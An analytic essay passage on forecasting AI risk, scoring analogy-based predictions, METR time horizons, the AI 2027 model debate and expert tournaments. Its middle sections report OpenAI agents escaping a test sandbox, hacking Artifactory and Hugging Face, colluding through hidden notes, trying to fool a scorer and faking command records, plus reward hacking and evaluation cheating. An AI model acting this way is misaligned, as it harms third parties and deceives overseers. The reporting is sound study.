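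But people can sometimes measure the parts of a model, unlike those of an analogy. A company that multiplies four measured rates, each typically off by 10 percent, will be off by about 21 percent if the errors are independent. The four guesses about the cost of treaty inspections were together off by a factor of 4, even with independent errors. Both chains have four steps, so the difference comes entirely from how well people know the steps. People can also remeasure a rate they doubt without changing the others, but they have nothing to measure if they doubt that AI is like Chernobyl.

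Even when forecasters use measured rates, they assume the future will be enough like the past for those rates to hold. This is usually a modest assumption for next month's website visitors, and a much larger one for AI systems unlike any that exist. Models of when advanced AI will arrive combine measured quantities, such as computing power, with guesses about what that power will achieve. Barnett's advice therefore reduces error when it replaces a comparison with something people can count, but not when it replaces one with an unsupported number.

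### How to test a long argument

Four questions help to decide whether a long argument deserves the low probability that multiplication gives it.

1. **Does each step depend on the one before?** If someone offers five separate reasons to expect a disaster, each with a 0.3 chance of being enough to cause it, a critic who multiplies them will get 0.2 percent. If the reasons are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 83 percent.
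2. **Does each probability assume that the earlier steps came true?** The forecaster should imagine having watched them happen and ask what else that would reveal. If all the probabilities are near 50 percent, including the late ones, the forecaster probably skipped this.
3. **Has the forecaster counted other routes?** This means looking for ways round each step, and then for obstacles that all the routes share.
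4. **Can anyone check a step before relying on the next?** Companies now compete to sell AI agents that carry out plans, so Carlsmith's premise about incentives looks much safer than the 80 percent he gave it in 2021. Treating it as certain raises his original product from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Nobody can check the premise about humanity losing power in the same way and still have time to use the answer.

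The warning about chlorofluorocarbons shows how checking the steps can strengthen a long argument. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases were too stable to break down near the ground, that they would drift up into the stratosphere, that ultraviolet light would split them there, and that the chlorine they released would destroy ozone. A critic who gave each of the four steps a 70 percent chance of being true would have given the whole argument 24 percent. But scientists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and instruments they sent up on balloons found both the gases and the chlorine. The hole in the ozone layer that researchers reported over Antarctica in 1985 turned out to depend on reactions on icy clouds, which the original argument had left out.

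## Predictions about AI made by analogy, compared with events

The argument about ozone grew stronger because other scientists could check its steps. Some forecasts that compare AI with an earlier case are now old enough to check too. Checking them requires a rule for what counts as a success, because without one almost any event seems to confirm somebody's analogy.

A prediction counts here if it meets three conditions:

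1. Its author published it before the events.
2. It follows from the analogy, so that somebody who knew the source case and the mapping would have expected the same thing.
3. A rival analogy predicted something different.

Andrew Ng's 2017 claim that AI is the new electricity is not a useful test of his analogy. AI has since reached most industries, but people who compare AI with a rival species expected that too. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like" made both technical and social predictions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the technical ones "eerily accurate" and say that the social ones were mostly wrong in direction. Neither result is evidence for or against an analogy, because Kokotajlo worked forward year by year from trends in AI itself.

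### AI as a technology like energy or transport

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on 23 June 2022, Robin Hanson described how AI would develop if it resembled broad categories of technology such as energy or transport. Many suppliers would sell systems with similar abilities at similar prices. Those abilities would increase gradually, no faster than customers could use them. Each system would be about as specialized as a human worker, and people would mostly deal with problems as they appeared. Hanson contrasted this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture, in which computers improve slowly until a single superintelligent system suddenly appears and overpowers everyone else.

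Hanson wrote five months before the release of ChatGPT, and what he said about suppliers has held up well. GPT-4 had no equal for about a year after March 2023, but since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. (Prices have been less similar, since DeepSeek charged a small fraction of what OpenAI did.)

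This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because his picture also includes slow improvement before the jump. Suppose the jump has a 5 percent chance of happening each year if he is right. The chance of four years without it is then 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, while Hanson's picture makes four such years almost certain. Someone who initially thought the two pictures equally likely should now give Hanson's a probability of about 55 percent.

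Two of Hanson's other predictions have done badly. First, AI abilities have grown faster than customers' use of them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, although they had been on sale for nearly a year. Second, the leading companies compete to sell one general system for most jobs rather than a separate system for each trade. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes training tasks as varied as completing a spreadsheet, recreating a software library and posting on a social media site.

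#### Were problems dealt with as they appeared?

The same report covers the best test so far of Hanson's claim about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's investigation traced the behaviour back to May:

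| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training can't reach files it needs and tries to break into Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for one another in Artifactory |
| 26 May | By now agents have used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the notes, but they advise that the test needn't stop |
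| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes Artifactory; OpenAI takes it offline and blocks the flaws it has found |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents soon find new ways to leave notes and reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and links it to the break-in |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

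Hanson can fairly claim that people dealt with this problem after it appeared, and that the damage was limited. The pause in training also fits his comparison with transport. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, and people still considered aircraft a normal technology. In Yudkowsky's picture, by contrast, a victim could not end a loss of control by revoking passwords, at least once the jump has happened.

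But unlike a grounded airliner, an AI agent can look for a way around a restriction. OpenAI blocked one set of flaws on 6 July, and its agents were using others two days later. Hanson also expected owners to notice failures quickly, as a taxi firm would if its AI stopped sending cars to passengers. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem several times without understanding what they had seen, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI detected it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

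Hanson wrote in 2022 that no current system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup, by which he meant taking control of some resources from their owners. By that loose definition, the agents mounted coups on a small scale, first taking control of OpenAI's package store and then of some of Hugging Face's servers. His forecast was right about the market, wrong about specialization and about abilities keeping pace with use, and only partly right about problems. His case for postponing work on AI risk depends most on the prediction about problems.

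### AI as electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published on 15 April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They contrast this view with the habit of treating AI like a separate species. The essay describes current AI, predicts its future and recommends how to treat it. The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published the same month, in which AI takes over AI research and transforms the world within a few years.

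The prediction that AI will change society slowly depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes new methods such as language models, products such as an AI code editor, early use by individuals, and the later adaptation of society. He compares this with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1920.

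#### How fast is slow?

The US Census Bureau found that under 4 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and about 9 percent by mid-2025. These figures are a poor comparison with the history of electricity, because a firm counts as a user whether it relies on AI for everything or for one small task. The share of working hours in which people use AI is more comparable to the share of factory power that came from electric motors.

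According to Narayanan's slides, about 40 percent of American adults use generative AI, but they use it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they use it for an average of between half an hour and three and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

Both sides can use these numbers. AI had reached a great many people but was doing little of their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the survey dates from 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out, whereas electric motors took about seventeen years to reach a share of about that size. If AI's spread is measured from the first artificial neural networks, in the 1950s, it is much slower than electricity's. The survey also came before the essay, so it can be a reason for the prediction but not evidence that the prediction came true.

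We can't score "slowly" because the two authors haven't put a number on it. In their guide of September 2025, they say they expect gradual effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing fast. They were puzzled that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, and said a breakthrough shouldn't lose them any. They also describe their thesis as almost a tautology to those who share it, and say its core is an account of causes rather than any particular effect. This is candid, but it means news about what AI can do will never test the thesis.

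Surprises don't test the analogy either. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI companions, and the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. They regard unpredictable social effects as normal for powerful technologies, as with cars and social media. That may be true, but it means a surprising harm fits the analogy as well as an expected one.

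Narayanan and Kapoor also make three more specific predictions. They expect the world in 2027 to be much like it was in 2025. *AI 2027* predicts nearly the opposite, so this is a good test, and much of it will be settled by the end of 2027. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They base these two predictions on their view that people with good tools are already near the limit in such tasks, and not on the history of electricity, so the results wouldn't be evidence for or against the analogy.

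#### A risk that arrived before the product

One general claim in the guide already has a counterexample. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society time and many opportunities to shape the effects. The comparison with electricity supports this, since a new motor design harms nobody outside the workshop until someone installs the motor. But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it harmed another company while OpenAI was still testing it.

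They could reply that giving thousands of agents tools and a network connection is a kind of deployment. That seems reasonable, but a developer can deploy agents this way on its own, before it has any customers, so slow adoption by customers would offer no protection.

OpenAI's later tests give more support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect that people can control AI through safeguards outside the model, without first giving it the right motives. OpenAI reran the hacking test with the software and instructions that surround its public product, and found that these could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the agents' actions. OpenAI ran these tests itself, with hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal if the company had used them.

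### AI as a wild animal, or as a new member of society

Ajeya Cotra compared AI with a baby chimpanzee in 2023. In 2024, Matthew Barnett offered his own picture, in which AIs grow up inside human society. In this picture, AIs share human concepts because they learn from human writing, they fill jobs shaped for people, and developers inspect them and select the ones that behave well. He expected progress to be incremental and oversight to increase. Because he offered it only as a picture, it's fair to judge only its general direction.

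The two pictures differ on where bad behaviour comes from. A chimpanzee attacks its keeper because a kind upbringing never changed its nature, while in Barnett's picture an AI's conduct follows from what its developers do to it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because investigators could read the agents' reasoning. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers, including Cotra, examined about 1,300 transcripts. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

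#### What the agents wanted

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve secret data called a flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those were impossible. According to OpenAI, the unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes.

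The agents were supposed to work alone, but on 8 July one of them began passing messages by creating folders in Artifactory and using the folder names as text. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Submitting it would have earned them full marks immediately, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag honestly. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, although OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't have one.

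They attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of learning how this scorer worked. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 attackers who joined at the busiest time:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared credentials or infrastructure | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
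| Because another agent assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several reasons. METR judged that the main reason was the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions for about 30 percent, though its staff had no time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass a test by cheating, and neither describes a wish to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, had already concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

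#### What each side can claim

Those who fear that AI is like a wild animal can point out that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already exchanging messages when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked records to appear to run one command while running another, although the fakes METR saw were small trials. Good conduct that disappears when a task can't be done honestly is shallow in roughly the way Cotra's comparison suggests.

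Barnett's side has a strong reply, that OpenAI had unintentionally trained the agents to do this, whereas keepers don't reward chimpanzees for biting. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another agent took control of its computer to change the time shown on a post, and OpenAI says that models received rewards in cases like these. Such cheating and probing became more common as training went on.

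The agents' motives were also easy to recognize. They apologized for false alarms and appointed owners for shared projects. One agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for data and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. The agents tried hard to fool the automatic scorer but rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

I expect both sides to see these facts as support for their own view. The origin of the behaviour favours Barnett, but its extent doesn't, because he expected developers to inspect their systems closely, and OpenAI found most of these patterns in training only when it went back to look.

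Self-sacrifice is the hardest behaviour to classify. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked ruining their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. Nate Soares's comparison with evolution lacks evidence of an aim that training never rewarded, and self-sacrifice comes closer to providing it than the cheating does. But many of the volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, and OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating spread from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

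METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR and OpenAI agreed on questions that didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is mainly what the wild-animal comparison is about. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and encouragement from other agents. That combination may be rare, but the behaviour isn't confined to one company. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their own systems had gone rogue too, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

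### The results so far

| Prediction | Rival prediction | Evidence to date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers will have similar abilities (Hanson, June 2022) | One system suddenly overtakes all the others | Several companies keep overtaking one another | Right so far, but the rival picture allows for quiet years first |
| Abilities won't outrun what customers can use (Hanson, June 2022) | Abilities may advance much faster than use | Hardly anyone used "thinking" models for nearly a year | Wrong in this case |
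| Systems will be as specialized as workers (Hanson, June 2022) | One system will have very general abilities | Leading companies sell one system for most jobs | Wrong so far |
| People will mostly deal with problems as they appear (Hanson, June 2022) | People won't be able to contain the first system that escapes control | Hugging Face ended the July attack; OpenAI had missed signs since May | Partly right |
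| AI's effects will spread slowly, as electricity's did (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) | AI transforms the world within a few years | Many users, but a small share of working hours in 2024 | Not decided |
| Risks arise when people deploy AI (Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, September 2025) | A system can do harm before release | An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face | Wrong in this case |
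| An AI may turn on people however well they raise it (Cotra, 2023) | AI's conduct will follow from its training, under growing oversight (Barnett, 2024) | Agents knowingly broke rules, after training had rewarded similar conduct | Not decided; the cause favours Barnett |

These seven verdicts can't give a reliable success rate for analogies, because they come from a few well-known forecasts, several of the rows depend on one incident, and some of the rivals are scenarios rather than analogies. It is more useful to look at which predictions were precise enough to fail. Hanson made several such predictions in a single paragraph, and although two have gone badly, his essay is a better forecast than many that could never be proved wrong.

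### What a correct prediction is worth

Electricity, the personal computer and the internet all took many years to change how firms worked, so someone reasoning from any of them would predict that companies will adopt AI slowly. If adoption is still slow in 2027 and the world looks much like it did in 2025, people will say that the comparison with electricity was right, but the outcome won't show that it was a better guide than the other two.

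An invented example shows how much credit electricity would deserve. A forecaster begins by giving four analogies equal weight as guides to AI. Three of them make slow adoption very likely, and the fourth makes it fairly unlikely. After observing slow adoption, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the probability that the analogy gave to it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent:

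| Analogy | Weight before | Probability it gave to slow adoption | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| The internet | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| The personal computer | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |
| A rival species | 25% | 0.3 | 10% |

The rival-species analogy loses more than half its weight, but the electricity analogy gains only five percentage points. If slow adoption had been likely only under the electricity analogy, and had a probability of 0.3 under each of the other three, the electricity analogy's weight would have risen to 50 percent.

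The three successful analogies lead to different predictions on other questions. In many countries electricity became a service that regulated monopolies supply over a shared grid, while personal computers became a product that anyone could make and sell with little supervision. Slow adoption of AI is no reason to prefer the electricity analogy and conclude that AI companies will end up as regulated utilities, because the personal computer analogy predicted slow adoption equally well.

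## Other ways to estimate a risk from AI

A forecaster who can't decide whether AI is more like electricity or the personal computer can start from AI itself, by extending a measured trend, modelling causes, asking a panel of experts, or testing what today's systems can do. Each method avoids some of the error of a bad analogy but introduces its own, and the forecaster usually still relies on an analogy later in the argument.

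### Extending a trend

The best-known trend in AI is in METR's *time horizon*, which measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do by how long they take a human expert. If a system has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

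1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has roughly this form:

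chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80 percent horizons were about five times shorter than 50 percent ones. That corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A system with a two-hour horizon would then do this well:

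| Time a human needs | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The top row is only a guess, because METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Still, the table supports a complaint by the psychologist Gary Marcus, who objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 percent is a low bar and that the graph doesn't address reliability. He is right that nobody should take a two-hour horizon to mean that a system can be left alone with two hours' worth of work. But the low bar doesn't explain the growth, since 80 percent horizons have grown at a similar rate.

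#### The starting date changes the forecast

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports three doubling times, depending on where the trend begins. The table below applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025 with a measured horizon of 320 minutes. Here, a month of work means 167 hours and a year means 2,000 hours.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Horizon of one month's work | Horizon of one year's work |
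|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The dates for a year's work span two and a half years, although all three rows use data from the same organisation. This is a version of the reference class problem. A forecaster who thinks new training methods permanently changed the pace in 2024 should use the last row, although it is based on the fewest models. A forecaster who thinks 2024 was a lucky stretch should use the first.

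The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up comes from the change in tasks.

#### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It relied on estimates for the other 26.

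Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top is nearly four doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every four months. In May, METR added a notice to its page saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

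Cheating makes the measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts, so a scoring decision could look like a change in ability.

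A doubling also may not mean the same thing at every point on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Models could therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. If so, a straight line on METR's graph shows a steady trend in task lengths, which isn't enough to show that AI itself is improving steadily.

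#### From a longer horizon to harm

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, but much real work has neither property. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with records from inside Google and OpenAI. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for vague instructions and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart would have given task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

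Part of this gap was already known, because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. That leaves a factor of three or four to explain. Some of it may come from Naam's method, since he used a general index of AI ability to estimate METR's horizon for the newest models. But other evidence also suggests that the tests overstate AI's ability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

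In November 2026 METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evidence of fast progress that is getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the result.

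Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't give the probability of a disaster. If a system can do a month of software work by 2027, whether it harms anyone will still depend on who can use it, what they or the system try to do, and how well others defend themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were skilled, but they also had impossible tasks and a flawed package store. METR's graph includes none of these factors, so a forecaster who wants to account for them has to build a model instead of extrapolating.

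### Modelling the causes

A *mechanism model* is a forecast built from stated causes and quantities in the target itself. The AI Futures Project published one alongside its *AI 2027* scenario to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version starts from METR's time horizon, sets the horizon that such a coder would need, and calculates how long AI will take to reach it, with some allowance for AI speeding up its own development. Running the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities produces a range of dates.

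The model's results depend heavily on the shape of the growth curve. In some runs the horizon grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. In others it grows *superexponentially*, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The following table leaves out the model's other parts and starts from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

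| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to one month's work | Months to ten years' work | Months to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 42 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 34 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 28 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 23 | 28 | 30 |

The last column comes from adding up the doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months. The horizon therefore reaches infinity after 45 months, however short it was at the start.

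#### The criticism

This curve is one of the main targets of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, thought the model lacked a strong theoretical justification and didn't fit past data well. He also objected that it gave no range for some of the quantities that most affected its answer. The 10 percent is one of these quantities. In the table, changing it to 5 percent moves the date for ten years' work by 14 months, and changing it to 15 percent moves the date by 9 months in the other direction.

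The 10 percent curve also makes the forecast depend surprisingly little on AI's present ability. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks today instead of 15-minute ones, it would reach month-long tasks about 27 months later with exponential growth, but only 8 months later with the 10 percent curve. This forecast barely changes when AI is sixty times less capable, so it depends more on the curve than on the evidence about AI.

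Others also doubted the curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to Titotal's critique, reports that its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. METR's analysis found that exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which, like the curve Titotal doubted, reaches infinity at a finite date.

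#### The reply

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some corrections and released an updated version. Titotal thought the update fixed a minority of the problems. Lifland still considered the model the "least bad" one available and argued that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it.

He also argued that later doublings should be easier, because someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one. And if AI eventually does everything people can, at any length, its horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend upward at some point, but they don't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that 10 percent is the right amount.

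Much of the remaining dispute was about what standards a forecasting model should meet. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. One reader argued the opposite, that a bad formal model can be worse than none, and cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake America's. Lifland is right that a written model is easier to correct than a hunch, but readers may remember the date and forget the 10 percent.

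#### How the forecast has done

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario *AI 2027*. It found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the pace, an event the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen in 2029.

A single measurement can mislead. In August 2025 GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took this as strong evidence against the superexponential curve, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of the year, and couldn't see how any model would get there in time. No model did, but by Naam's account Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by only months at that point.

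The verdict also depends on what people measure. Naam finds that the original scenario overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks AI can do. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario, because he looks at how much AI speeds up AI research. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Both could be right, because AI might speed up research a great deal while people still divide the work into short pieces.

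That speed-up is an important input to any such model, and researchers have started to estimate it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. A forecaster who used 12 as the speed-up in overall progress would have predicted a date far too early.

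Even the 1.9 is hard to interpret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. A forecaster who attributes all of the acceleration to AI would predict a feedback loop, in which better AI produces better AI, while one who attributes it to spending would predict a slowdown when the money runs short.

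A mechanism model therefore typically goes wrong because a cause is wrong or missing. A modeller can include every known uncertainty about the numbers and still get a narrow range of wrong dates, because all the runs share the same structure. The AI Futures model also forecasts an ability, superhuman coding. To get from there to a catastrophe, its authors had to imagine how companies and governments would behave, and they wrote a story about it.

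### Asking experts and skilled forecasters

People can also estimate the probability of harm directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged arguments and revised their answers over several months. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for distant events they rewarded participants partly for predicting others' forecasts.

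These were the median answers about AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.4% | 3% |

The experts' figures are about six and eight times as high as the other group's. Months of argument, with money offered for good persuasion and accurate forecasts, did little to narrow the gap. Averaging the two figures for extinction gives 1.7 percent, but perhaps hardly anyone in either group believed that number.

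#### What the early results showed

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. The institute checked four about AI, including when a system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

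Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four errors count less against them than four independent mistakes would, because all four answers depended on how fast language models improved, and misjudging that would have made every answer wrong.

The results are only weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.4 percent by giving AI a 20 percent chance of becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a 2 percent chance of causing extinction if it did. Raising the first number to 80 percent would raise the forecast to 1.6 percent, still about half the experts' figure. The rest of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, and winning an olympiad medal doesn't show that. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of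 existential risk.

#### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In results from spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

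The superforecasters' date was only three years earlier than the experts'. The two groups may still disagree about the danger, because predicting when AI will gain an ability is different from estimating the probability of extinction. The institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

A survey's answer categories can also introduce analogies. In one of its earlier surveys, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 against past technologies. The typical expert chose a "technology of the century", such as electricity or the car, and gave about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press. These categories describe only the size of the effect, so an expert could choose the one that includes electricity without expecting AI to spread as slowly. But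 someone who thinks AI resembles a rival species has no obvious category to choose, and readers could easily take the result as expert support for the analogy with electricity.

A panel typically errs when its members all make the same mistake, which can happen because they read the same articles and have never seen an event of this kind. Unless the organizers ask for reasons, an outsider also can't tell whether a panelist's estimate of 3 percent came from a model, a trend or science fiction.

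### Testing dangerous abilities directly

The last method is to give an AI system a dangerous task under safe conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this with *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a system tries to break into. One represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture completely. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

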